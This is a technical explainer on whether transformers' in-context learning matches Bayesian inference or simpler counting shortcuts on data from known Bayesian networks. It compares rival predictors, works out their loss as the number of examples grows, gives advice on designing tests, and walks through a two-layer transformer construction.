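# Whether in-context learning performs probabilistic inference or a simpler shortcut on data with known dependencies

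## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt to a task from examples in its input, while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. It is best known from large language models, which can often handle a new case after a few worked ones in the prompt. Researchers have argued since 2021 about how networks do this. A network may perform something close to statistical inference on the examples, or it may apply a cruder rule that gives good answers on most inputs. One way to tell, at least for small networks, is to use artificial data whose dependencies the experimenter has chosen.

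Suppose a network receives twenty records of credit-card purchases. Each record has yes/no answers to four questions: whether the card holder is under thirty (A), whether the purchase was fraudulent (F), whether someone bought gas with the card in the previous day (G), and whether someone bought jewelry (J). A twenty-first record has only the first three answers, and the network must give a probability for the fourth. The twenty complete records are the context, and the incomplete one is the query. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) uses a slightly larger version of this example.

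Suppose the query shows a young card holder, a fraudulent purchase and no gas purchase. Six of the twenty records match it on age and fraud, and four of those six include jewelry, which suggests a probability of 4/6, or 0.67. Only two of the six also lack a gas purchase, and one of those two includes jewelry, so matching on all three variables gives 0.5. Seven of the twenty records include jewelry, which gives 0.35. All three are true frequencies from the same data, and choosing among them requires knowing which variables depend on which.

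A Bayesian network supplies that knowledge. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are the variables, together with one probability distribution for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Let fraud influence both gas and jewelry purchases, and let age influence jewelry alone. The joint distribution is then a product of small pieces:

P(A, F, G, J) = P(A) · P(F) · P(G | F) · P(J | A, F)

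Eight numbers specify this distribution, while an unrestricted distribution over four yes/no variables needs fifteen. Four of the eight make up the conditional probability table for jewelry, which has one row for each combination of age and fraud.

Given this graph, 0.67 is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the table entry that makes the observed records most probable. The gas entry is a trap. Gas and jewelry may well go together across the records, since fraud affects both, but once a record shows whether there was fraud, gas adds nothing. The answer of 0.5 is wasteful more than wrong, because with enough records it would settle on the same value as the estimate from the parents. The overall frequency of jewelry would in general stay wrong however many records arrived. (Parents are relative to an order of the variables. Heckerman shows that a careless order for his fraud variables links every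 one of them to every other, so experiments fix the order beforehand.)

The question concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Transformers Simulate MLE for Sequence Generation in Bayesian Networks* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2025) arranges the input as a grid with one column per record and the query in the last column, with zeros where its answer is missing. A transformer's main operation, attention, gives each column a weight based on how well it matches the query, using a standard learned in training. It then averages the columns using those weights, which add up to one. If the six records with the right age and fraud entries share nearly all the weight equally, the average of their jewelry entries is 4/6. If all twenty records share it, the average is 7/20. Because attention can compute either average, its presence doesn't show whether a network uses a careful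 rule or a crude one.

### What the weights can hold and what the examples must supply

The model trains on thousands of such contexts. In the usual design, every context has the same graph but new tables drawn from one fixed distribution. Feder and Urbanke (2026) conclude in *Learning Source Structure* that, for any data of this kind, training cannot reveal the parameters of the next sequence, only the family it belongs to and how parameters vary within that family. The model can therefore store the graph and the range of plausible table entries in its weights, but only the twenty records can show whether young holders of defrauded cards buy jewelry in 60% or 80% of cases in this context.

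The stored part matters a lot when records are few. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution over possible table entries before any data, and averages those entries, weighting each by its probability given the data. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, four cases out of six yield an estimate of 5/8, or 0.625. Cao and colleagues draw their table entries from two bands, 0.15 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.85, with equal chances. Under that prior, the same six records make the upper band much more likely, and the estimate is about 0.72. The raw frequency, about 0.67, lies between the two estimates.

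Feder and Urbanke measured how much such stored knowledge improves predictions, using coins instead of tables. They trained one small transformer on sequences from coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on sequences from coins of any bias. They then tested both on the first kind of coin and measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. Over 256 predictions, the total log loss of the transformer with the narrower training was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The exact Bayesian calculations for the two priors differ by 2.290 bits.

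Training can also store a graph in a transformer's weights. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a fixed, hidden graph linked each position to an earlier one, while the transition probabilities changed from sequence to sequence. The position weights in the first attention layer converged to the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of which node links to which. The second layer could then look for earlier places where the parent had the same value as the query and average over what followed. For a simplified model and graphs with at most one parent per node, the paper proves that training reaches this solution, because the training signal for the attention weights is largest between the positions that share the most information, which are the linked ones.

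None of this requires a network to store the graph. Neither a rule that matches on every earlier variable nor one that ignores the other variables needs it. If the experimenter changes the graph from one context to the next, the network must also infer the graph from the examples, which is a much harder problem.

### What "doing inference" can mean

Heckerman uses "probabilistic inference" only for computing a probability from a network whose tables are already known, such as the chance of fraud given the other entries. He uses "learning" for estimating the tables. People debating transformers use "inference" for both together, and they also shift between claims of quite different strength.

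The weakest claim is that a network's outputs agree with those of an inference rule on ordinary inputs, meaning fresh contexts from the training distribution. Testing it requires comparing predicted probabilities. There is good reason to expect agreement with one rule in particular, the Bayes predictor. For a given context and query, average log loss is lowest for a predictor that reports the true distribution of the answer given everything in the input. When the tables are new each time, the Bayes predictor gives that distribution by averaging over all possible tables, weighted by their probability given the context. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) set out this argument in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and note that it holds for any architecture, so it cannot show that a particular network reaches the target. They therefore also ran experiments. In one task, the network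 had to learn a one-to-one matching of twenty symbols to twenty others from the pairs seen so far. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such matchings and training used 100,000 sequences, so memorizing matchings could not help. On symbols not yet seen in the sequence, the predictions differed from the exact posterior by only 0.0008 nats on average. Agarwal and colleagues state explicitly that this result describes the function from inputs to outputs, and that they are not claiming the network is uncertain about its own weights.

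Even a close match does not settle what the network has learned. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) construct two priors for a regression problem that, after one observation, lead to the same average prediction for a new point. The full predictive distribution has one peak under the first prior and two under the second, so comparing averages would miss the difference. Comparing full distributions for the next item helps but can still fail to distinguish different beliefs. They therefore have the network continue a sequence many times and compute the underlying frequency from each continuation. The spread of those frequencies approximates the network's implicit posterior. For a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, it closely matched the exact answer.

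A stronger claim is that the outputs still agree when conditions change. The argument from training loss doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only inputs that are likely in training. The evidence has to come from longer or shorter contexts, withheld cases, or data that break the assumptions behind the rule. Agarwal and colleagues trained networks on hidden-state sequences with 20 predictions and tested them with 30 and 50, to distinguish a procedure that repeats at every step from one fitted to a fixed length. A test can also use data on which the rule does badly. Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols of a source so that its supposed structure no longer held, and calculated in advance how badly a Bayes predictor with the old assumptions would do. In one setting, they predicted a lasting excess loss of 2.237 bits per symbol and measured 2.309 for the transformer. A shared failure of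 that size is better evidence than a shared success, because many different rules succeed on easy data.

The strongest claim is that the network's intermediate steps carry out the rule. Testing it requires finding a quantity in the activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to an output) that correlates with, for example, a posterior probability, then changing that quantity and checking that the output shifts as the rule requires. The correlation alone is not enough, because the network might never use the quantity. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, ran this test on networks of only 4,051 parameters. Their data came from graphs with one parent and two children. If each child matches its parent 80% of the time, one "yes" child moves the odds of a "yes" parent from even to 4 to 1, two move them to 16 to 1, and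 one "yes" and one "no" leave them even. For one set of symbols, they withheld from training every case in which the network had to infer the parent from both children. The networks did far better on those cases than a random baseline, though their error was about ten times their overall error. The researchers also found a representation of the evidence about the parent inside the networks, and altering it changed the predictions as Bayes' rule requires.

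Mohammadpour and Franke also object to reading too much into attention patterns such as the adjacency matrix that Nichani and colleagues found. In that study's data, the dependencies run between fixed positions, so a network that tracks positions will reproduce the dependency graph more or less automatically. This makes a causal mechanism within the model look the same as the causal structure behind the data. Mohammadpour and Franke distinguish the two by shuffling the order of the symbols.

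### How the dispute arose

The Bayesian account goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They supposed that every training document has a hidden concept, which a model must infer to predict the next word well. In short biographies, for instance, a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. When a prompt lists people with their nationalities, each pair is evidence that shifts probability toward the concept linking names to nationalities, and the prediction averages over the concepts that remain plausible. Xie and colleagues proved that this can succeed even though a list of unrelated people looks unlike any training document, provided the right concept is distinct enough from the others. But the proof assumes a model that fits the training distribution exactly, which real networks may not do.

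Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that transformers can depart from the Bayes predictor in a way that helps on new tasks. They trained transformers on linear regression with a limited number of tasks, each a fixed set of coefficients. The Bayes predictor for this training assigns probability only to those sets of coefficients. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like this predictor and did badly on new tasks. Beyond a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, further training brought it closer to ridge regression, a standard method that suits coefficients from the whole range, although the Bayes predictor would have achieved a lower training loss.

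"Non-Bayesian" in that title applies only with respect to the tasks the network had been trained on. Ridge regression is itself the Bayes predictor for a Gaussian prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the change as a shift between two Bayes predictors, with a tradeoff between lower loss and a simpler solution. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes four algorithms for sequences in which each state depends on the one before. All four are Bayes predictors, but they differ in their priors and in whether they use single states or pairs. Even a crude shortcut can therefore count as Bayesian, since a predictor that uses only single states ignores the dependency.

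Theory has not removed the ambiguity. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) still describes two views in the field: that the transformer approximates a Bayes rule, and that it acts as an algorithm run on the context. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a model's error into its distance from the Bayes predictor and an uncertainty about the task that no model can avoid. This split holds for poor predictors as well as good ones, so the title's claim depends on their bound for that distance, which they prove for a simplified transformer whose attention treats all examples equally.

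A useful test therefore has to specify the prior and the dependencies that a network is supposed to be using. Natural text does not allow this, because nobody knows its true posterior. Regression allows it for priors, but has few dependencies among variables for a network to use or ignore. With a known graph, the experimenter can compute every candidate rule's answer and then look for queries on which the answers differ. In the credit-card case, changing only the query's gas entry from "no" to "yes" leaves the estimate from the true parents at 0.67, but raises the estimate from all earlier variables from 0.5 to 0.75, since three of the four records that now match include jewelry. The overall frequency stays at 0.35. It would also stay there if the fraud entry changed, although that change should move any predictor that uses the parents.

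## Writing down the rival predictors and finding where they differ

Seven rival predictors matter for a test of this kind, and one small network with four yes/no variables is enough to compare them.

A, B and C are independent fair coins. D is 1 with probability 0.8 if A and B differ and with probability 0.2 if they agree. The variables come in the order A, B, C, D, so C precedes D without being its parent. The context holds N complete examples. The query gives values a, b and c, and the predictor must give the probability that D is 1. In the formulas, n(…) is the number of context examples that meet the condition in brackets.

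### Counting with and without the graph

Graph-based counting uses only the examples that match the query on the parents of D:

P(D = 1) = n(D = 1, A = a, B = b) / n(A = a, B = b)

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate for someone who knows the graph. A yes/no variable with k yes/no parents has a table with 2^k rows (Dombowsky and Dunson, 2025, *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage*), so the table for D, which has two parents, has four rows.

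Full-table counting requires a match on everything that comes earlier:

P(D = 1) = n(D = 1, A = a, B = b, C = c) / n(A = a, B = b, C = c)

That makes eight rows. With enough examples the two rules agree, as in the credit-card case. Similarly, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* proves that when each state in a sequence depends only on the previous one, the best predictor in long contexts stays the same even if it can also use the state before that. With fewer examples, the two rules can differ because the full table spreads the same examples over twice as many rows. The chance that none of N examples matches the query is (3/4)^N for graph-based counting and (7/8)^N for full-table counting. These chances are 24% and 51% at N = 5, and 0.3% and 7% at N = 20.

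Cao and colleagues use full-table counting as a baseline, which they call "naive inference" and correctly define as maximum likelihood on a fully connected network, in which every earlier variable is a parent. This baseline allows for every possible dependency and therefore needs more data. Their conclusion that transformers use the graph "instead of treating all variables as independent observations" could be misread as saying that the baseline assumes independence. A transformer that beats the baseline has avoided wasting examples on irrelevant variables. In short contexts, though, a rule that ignores all dependencies can also beat it on many tables, because that rule uses every example rather than only those with matching values of the earlier variables. Excluding an independence shortcut therefore requires comparing the transformer with a predictor that assumes independence.

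When a variable has many parents, some combinations of their values never appear in the data, and the counting ratio for those empty rows is undefined, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out. Cao and colleagues let both of their baselines assign probability zero to every outcome in an empty row, so part of any gap between network and baseline in short contexts reflects this convention. A fairer comparison would use a reasonable default for empty rows, such as 0.5.

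### The independence shortcuts

The marginal predictor reports how often D is 1 in the context, whatever the query shows:

P(D = 1) = n(D = 1) / N

Naive Bayes does use the query, but it treats A, B and C as unrelated to one another once D is given. For each value d of D it multiplies frequencies from the context,

P(D = d) ∝ P(d) · P(a | d) · P(b | d) · P(c | d),

and then rescales the two products so that they add up to one. It can still classify surprisingly well, as Dash and Cooper (2004) recall in *Model Averaging for Prediction with Discrete Bayesian Networks*.

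Naive Bayes fails completely on this example. A is 1 in half of the examples with D = 1 and half of those with D = 0, because A affects D only through whether it agrees with B. The same is true of B, and C has no effect on D. Each factor therefore converges to the same value for D = 1 and D = 0, and naive Bayes converges to 0.5, as does the marginal predictor. In short contexts both fluctuate around 0.5, and naive Bayes fluctuates more because it multiplies several noisy frequencies.

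The failure depends on the probability table as much as on the graph, so two experiments with the same graph can differ entirely in what they can detect. Suppose the arrows from A and B to D stay the same, but D is 1 with probability 0.2 if both coins show 0, 0.5 if only one shows 1, and 0.8 if both do. Each coin now carries information about D by itself. When both coins show 1, naive Bayes converges to 0.775 instead of 0.8, and its excess log loss averages less than 0.001 nats (units of the natural logarithm). In a long context, no realistic experiment could distinguish naive Bayes from graph-based counting on this data.

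### Predictors with a prior

The Bayes predictor with a known graph replaces the single best table entry with an average. If θ is the chance that D is 1 in the row for a and b, then

P(D = 1) = ∫ θ · p(θ | context) dθ,

where p(θ | context) is the distribution of θ after seeing the examples. Suppose that the rows are unrelated beforehand and every value of θ is equally likely. The integral then has a simple solution, the add-one rule:

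P(D = 1) = [n(D = 1, A = a, B = b) + 1] / [n(A = a, B = b) + 2]

Statisticians also call this the Laplace estimator, and *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) lists it with a common variant that adds one half to each count. With the Laplace estimator, an empty row now gives 0.5.

Dombowsky and Dunson call such added constants "prior cell counts" and show how much the choice can matter. Their example table has 25 records in six rows, with frequencies that include 0 out of 5, 0 out of 3 and 3 out of 3. For the row with 3 out of 3, adding 0.01 to each count gives an estimate of 0.997, while adding 10 gives 0.57. The smaller constant gave an estimate closer to the true value in that row but further from it in another. Dombowsky and Dunson therefore drop the assumption that the rows are unrelated and give them a common average, so that estimates for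 rows with few records also use data from rows with more. If an experimenter draws tables this way, the Bayes predictor no longer depends only on the examples that match the query.

When the graph itself may change from context to context, the optimal predictor is Bayesian model averaging. With a fixed order of the variables, it averages over the possible parent sets S of D:

P(D = 1) = Σ P(S | context) · P(D = 1 | S, context)

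Each parent set has its own add-one prediction, weighted by the set's prior probability times its marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed D values, averaged over all tables for that parent set. Under uniform priors, a row with n examples, k of which have D = 1, contributes a factor of k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! to it. We can treat each variable separately in this way if the prior factors into one term per variable, an assumption that *Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (2013) calls structure modularity.

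D has eight possible parent sets. An idealized context could have 40 examples, five for each combination of A, B and C, with D equal to 1 in four of the five when A and B differ and in one of the five when they agree. If all eight sets are equally likely beforehand, the true set, {A, B}, has a probability of 90% after these examples, {A, B, C} has 8%, and the other six share the remaining 2%. For a query in which A and B differ, {A, B} gives a 0.75 probability that D is 1, {A, B, C} gives 0.71 and the rest give 0.5, so the weighted average is 0.74. Graph-based counting gives 0.8.

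The two kinds of wrong parent set lose probability at different rates as N grows. The odds against a set that lacks A or B grow exponentially with N, and Wakayama and Suzuki prove an exponential rate of this kind for several types of regression problem. The odds against adding C grow only about as fast as N², because the larger set can still express the true rule and is penalized only for having more table entries to estimate. Dash and Cooper prove that, for a given data set and order, a single network with suitable tables makes the same predictions as the whole average over graphs. Outputs alone therefore cannot show that a trained model represents several graphs, so the evidence has to come from its internals.

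The last predictor recalls tables from training. If training used only K different tables, with entries θ₁ to θ_K for the query's row, the Bayes predictor for that training set is

P(D = 1) = Σ w_k · θ_k, with w_k proportional to P(context | table k).

Suppose training used only two tables for D, the one above and its reverse. Every example then helps to tell them apart, whatever its values of A and B. If four of five examples fit the first table and one fits the second, the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of the first, and the prediction for a query with A and B different is 0.79. Graph-based counting would have no matching example in 24% of such contexts. The advantage of recall can last a long time. For sequences over ten states and 128 training tables, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* calculates that recall is close to its final accuracy after about 100 steps,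 while the add-one rule needs about 10,000 steps to become comparable. On new tables recall fails, as it did for the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues.

### Excess loss and context length

The gap between the counting rules and the shortcuts depends on N. If a row has n examples and true probability p, the observed frequency q varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. The excess log loss from reporting q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and reported distributions, which is about (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) for small errors. The average of (q − p)² is the variance, so the terms in p cancel and the average excess loss is about 1/(2n).

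Now suppose that the query falls in this row with probability w. The row then holds about wN examples, so it adds w · 1/(2wN) = 1/(2N) to the expected loss. A rare row has a worse estimate but matters less often, and the two effects cancel exactly. Summing over the rows gives

excess log loss ≈ rows / (2N) nats.

For D this is 2/N with the graph and 4/N with the full table. The rate agrees with a known limit. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) gives the lowest expected loss that any estimator can guarantee for a variable with K values as (K − 1)/(2n), up to smaller terms, which is 1/(2n) for a binary variable. The add-one rule's worst-case loss is about twice that, roughly 1/n, and occurs when an outcome is certain but the rule assigns it a probability of only (n + 1)/(n + 2). *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models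 via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) explains that the estimator that reaches the limit adds an amount that depends on the count itself.

An independence shortcut predicts 0.5 where the true probability is 0.8 or 0.2, which adds 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats to its expected loss at every N. In short contexts, sampling noise increases the loss further.

The formula is a large-sample approximation and is rough for small samples. The table compares it with exact averages for the example, using the add-one rule for every count.

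| N | Graph-based: formula | Graph-based: exact | Full-table: formula | Full-table: exact | Marginal: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.128 | 0.800 | 0.156 | 0.253 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.094 | 0.215 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.198 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.194 |

At N = 5 the formula is too high by a factor of three to five. It assumes small errors, but a smoothed rule predicts 0.5 when a row is empty and loses only 0.193. By the formula, full-table counting should do worse than the shortcut until N is about 21, but with smoothing it is already ahead at N = 5.

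The exact figures show that the best context length for a test depends on which predictors it compares. The gap between graph-based and full-table counting is widest at around 10 to 20 examples, where it is about 0.035 nats. It falls to 0.014 at N = 100 and to 0.005 at N = 400, so testing only long contexts makes it hard to tell whether a network uses the graph or the full table. The gap between graph-based counting and the marginal predictor grows from 0.125 nats at N = 5 to 0.18 at N = 100, so an independence shortcut is easier to detect in long contexts.

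Adding irrelevant variables widens the range of N over which the two predictors differ. In a chain of eight yes/no variables, each depending only on the one before, predicting the eighth takes 2 rows with the graph and 128 with the full table. If all 128 combinations are equally likely, there is a 46% chance at N = 100 that no example matches the query on all seven earlier variables. Graph-based counting has about 50 matching examples at that point and loses about 0.01 nats. The formula gives 0.64 nats for the full table, but that figure is no longer meaningful because always answering 0.5 would lose much less on tables like these.

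A calculation by Feder and Urbanke tests the rule on larger tables, where one counts free entries instead of rows. They built sequences from two independent parts, one with two values and one with eight, and hid each pair of values behind one of 16 labels. The two parts together have 58 free entries, while an unrestricted table over the labels has 240. After 1,024 steps, the formula gives excess losses of 0.041 and 0.169 bits, and the Bayes predictors that Feder and Urbanke computed had losses of 0.038 and 0.124 bits. The formula is close for the 58 entries but again too high for the 240, where each row has few observations.

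### Why training does not reward maximum likelihood

The table used smoothed counts because plain frequencies assign probability zero to anything that has not yet occurred. *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* (2026) notes that this makes their expected log loss infinite. The problem is common in short contexts. With 20 examples of A, B, C and D, there is a 36% chance that at least one example matches and all the matching examples have the same outcome, in which case graph-based counting gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A network that copied it would eventually incur an infinite loss.

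Training instead rewards a prediction that depends on how the experimenter draws the tables. Suppose the entries are spread evenly within each of Cao and colleagues' two bands, 0.15 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.85, and one example matches the query, with outcome 1. Maximum likelihood gives 1.0 and the add-one rule gives 2/3, or 0.667. The Bayes predictor divides the chance of two 1s in a row, which is the average of θ² over the prior (0.3275), by the chance of the first 1, which is the average of θ (0.5). This gives 0.655.

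To see why 0.655 is the best answer, collect all the training cases in which exactly one example matched and had outcome 1. The other examples carry no information about this row, so the network has no reason to treat the cases differently. In 65.5% of them the answer to the query is 1. A network that reports q for all of them has an average loss of

−0.655 · ln q − 0.345 · ln(1 − q),

and this is smallest at q = 0.655. The same reasoning works for every possible context. Feder and Urbanke state it as an identity: the expected log loss of any predictor equals that of the Bayes predictor plus the average divergence between the two. The extra term is zero only if the predictions are the same.

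The add-one rule is also a Bayes predictor, but it assumes a uniform prior, which these tables do not follow. With a single matching example, this barely affects the average loss, which is 0.6443 nats for the Bayes predictor and 0.6446 for the add-one rule, so a test built on single matches could not separate them. Maximum likelihood capped at 0.99 would lose 1.6 nats. Longer runs separate the predictors much better. After ten matching examples that all had outcome 1, maximum likelihood gives that outcome a probability of 1.0, the add-one rule 0.92 and the Bayes predictor 0.80. No table entry in training exceeds 0.85, so a network that has learned the prior should never predict a probability above that, however long the run.

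The three predictions converge as the number of matching examples, n, grows. The add-one rule differs from the raw frequency by at most 1/(n + 2), while the raw frequency typically differs from the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The prior's influence fades in a similar way, because the data eventually rule out all but a narrow range of θ, provided the prior allowed for the true value. With 100 matching examples and a true value of 0.8, the add-one correction is about 0.006 and the sampling error about 0.04.

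In long contexts, the maximum likelihood and Bayes predictors agree, so a transformer that matches one also matches the other. In short contexts they differ, and the Bayes predictor has lower log loss. Cao and colleagues write in their title that transformers "simulate" maximum likelihood, but they also report that their transformers sometimes do better than graph-based counting when examples are few, which they attribute to a prior learned from the training data. That result fits the Bayes predictor better than maximum likelihood, though it doesn't show that the transformers match the exact posterior.

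### Choosing the graph, the variable and the context lengths

These calculations suggest an order of work for anyone designing such a test.

1. Choose a variable with at least one parent and at least one earlier variable that is not a parent. Otherwise graph-based and full-table counting are the same rule. In the densest graph that Cao and colleagues use, variable 3 qualifies, while variable 0 has no parents and variable 2 has every earlier variable as a parent. Variables like 0 and 2 are still useful as controls, since a network that does badly on them has a problem unrelated to the choice between these two rules.

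2. Choose tables on which the parents matter jointly, as A and B do for D. Random tables dilute the test. If each of four entries is high or low with equal chances, only 2 of the 16 patterns depend purely on whether the parents agree. With fair-coin parents and entries at the middle of Cao and colleagues' ranges, naive Bayes loses 0.16 nats on those two patterns but only about 0.04 on average over all sixteen. It is better to report the two patterns separately. They are also harder to learn, because neither parent tells anything about D alone, and a training process that picks up one dependency at a time has nothing to start from. A failure there calls for a second test with a milder table before anyone concludes that the network cannot use two parents.

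3. Fix the distribution of the tables and compute all the rivals on the same contexts, with a stated rule for empty rows. Then measure how far apart the rivals are from one another, before training any network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* shows what can go wrong otherwise. With many training tables, two of its four predictors, the ones that use only single-state frequencies, were both close to a uniform guess, and the network therefore resembled both at once.

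4. Choose context lengths from those distances. For a variable like D, 10 to 20 examples separate graph-based from full-table counting, and 100 or more expose an independence shortcut. The prior shows up where few examples match the query, especially when they all agree. To detect recall, one needs new tables along with the training tables.

5. Score predicted probabilities and not just the likelier outcome. At N = 100, graph-based and full-table counting differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy on D, although the excess log loss of the full table is nearly twice as high. Since the experimenter knows the true probabilities, the excess loss can come directly from them, without the noise of sampled answers. The score should also allow for mixtures. Wurgaft and colleagues place each network on a scale between a predictor that recalls training tasks and one that generalizes, and they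 find networks at intermediate points.

6. Change one entry of the query and leave the context alone, as in the credit-card case. Here C takes the place of the gas purchase. If A flips, any rule that uses the parents should move from near 0.8 to near 0.2, or back, once the context is long enough. Mohammadpour and Franke ran this kind of check on their small networks. Changing the parent shifted the predicted distribution for a child by 0.56 on average, measured as total variation distance (for a yes/no variable, the change in the probability of "yes"), where the true shift was 0.60. Changing the other child while the parent was known shifted it by no more than the networks' ordinary error.

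## What a two-layer transformer is able to compute

A transformer can learn graph-based counting only if some setting of its weights implements it. Cao and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that two layers are enough. For any Bayesian network and any tolerance ε > 0, some two-layer transformer has output within ε of the graph-based frequencies. The weights stay moderate in size if no variable has many parents.

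The theorem measures closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, the distance between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.1. Small changes to very small probabilities barely affect this distance, but they can greatly change the log loss. If graph-based counting gives an outcome a probability of 0, a network within 0.01 of it may give that outcome a probability of 0 or 0.01. If the outcome occurs, the log loss is infinite for a probability of 0 and 4.6 nats for 0.01, so the theorem does little to limit the loss that training minimizes.

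### The input and the size of the weights

For the four-variable network from the previous section, in which D tends to be 1 when A and B differ, the input grid has N example columns followed by the query column. Each column has 18 entries. Eight hold the variables' values, two per variable, with a 1 for the observed value and a 0 for the other. The query's two entries for D are both 0. Another eight entries in each column mark the variable to be predicted and are the same in every column. The last two are 1 in the query column and 0 elsewhere, so that the transformer can distinguish the query from the examples.

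The theorem also limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Most have a norm of at most 1. The matrix that stores the graph has a stated limit of 2√(k + 1), where k is the largest number of parents of any variable. The two that compare examples with the query have a limit of 3 ln(MdN/ε), for N examples and M variables with d possible values each. Multiplying the number of examples by 1,000 therefore adds only about 21 to this limit.

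The limit on the norm of the graph matrix is too low for some graphs. It depends on how many parents a variable has, but in the matrix that Cao and colleagues construct, having many children also raises the norm. For one root with 99 children, the formula gives 2.8, while the actual norm is at least 20. This doesn't make the output less accurate, but keeping the weights moderate also requires limiting the number of children per variable.

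### The construction, step by step

The first layer removes everything irrelevant to the target. Cao and colleagues set its attention to zero, so only the feed-forward part acts, and it processes each column separately.

1. It subtracts 2 from every value entry that belongs to the target or to one of its parents. The stored graph determines which entries these are, given the marked target.
2. It replaces negative numbers with 0. The entries for A, B and D were at most 1 before the subtraction, so they all become 0, while those for C survive.
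3. It subtracts the result from the original column. This deletes C and leaves A, B and D as they were.

The second layer compares each example with the query. The attention score of an example is s times the number of parents on which it agrees with the query, where s is a positive constant that sets how sharply attention favors better matches. D adds nothing to the score because its entries in the query are 0. The query column would match itself perfectly, so the construction uses the query's marker to lower that column's score by s·d.

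Attention then turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. All exact matches have the same score and so the same weight. Any other example scores at least s lower, so its weight is at most e^(−s) times that of an exact match. When s is large, the exact matches share nearly all the weight equally. The weighted average of the D entries is then the frequency of each outcome among the exact matches, which is what graph-based counting computes.

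Here is the calculation for six examples and the query A = 1, B = 0, C = 1.

| Column | A | B | C | D | Matching parents | Weight, s = 1 | Weight, s = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Example 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Example 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Example 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.000 |
| Example 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.000 |
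| Example 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| Query | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – | 0.034 | 0.000 |

With s = 25, the output for D = 1 is 2/3, the frequency among the first three examples. Full-table counting would use only example 1, which also matches on C, and would output 1. The marginal predictor would output 3/6.

The proof sets s to 3 ln(MdN/ε), about 25 here for a tolerance of 0.01, although s = 4 would already meet the tolerance on these six examples. With s = 1 the output is only 0.53, because partial matches also receive weight and the query column receives 3% of it. At s = 0 every column counts equally, and the output, once rescaled to add up to one, is the overall frequency of 0.5. Lowering s is therefore enough to turn this circuit from graph-based counting into the marginal predictor. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove a similar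 result for sequences and find that trained transformers use intermediate settings.

### What follows from the proof

The first layer's weights encode the graph by specifying which variables to keep for each possible target, and the context cannot change these weights. This layer is necessary only because the same network must predict every variable in turn. If the target were always D, the second layer could leave C out of its comparison.

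Cao and colleagues state that the weights do not depend on which variable is the target, but the final readout matrix in their proof does, since it picks out the target's entries. A readout that adds up the entries of all the variables would remove this dependence. When there are exact matches, it gives the same answer, because the other variables' entries cancel in the last column. The new readout's norm is √M instead of 1.

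The number of examples hardly affects how well the construction works. N enters the formula for s only to cover the worst case, in which just one of the N examples is an exact match. In a typical context, the numbers of matching and non-matching examples grow in proportion, so the weight on non-matching examples stays about the same at every length. A network that had learned this construction with 100 examples per context should therefore also work with 20 or 400, which an experiment can check.

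#### When no example matches

The proof assumes that at least one example matches the query on all parents. Without one, graph-based counting is undefined, but the attention layer still produces an answer. With the first three examples removed from the table, examples 4 and 5 have the highest score, with one matching parent each, and they share the weight. Both have D = 0, so the network gives D = 1 a probability of practically zero.

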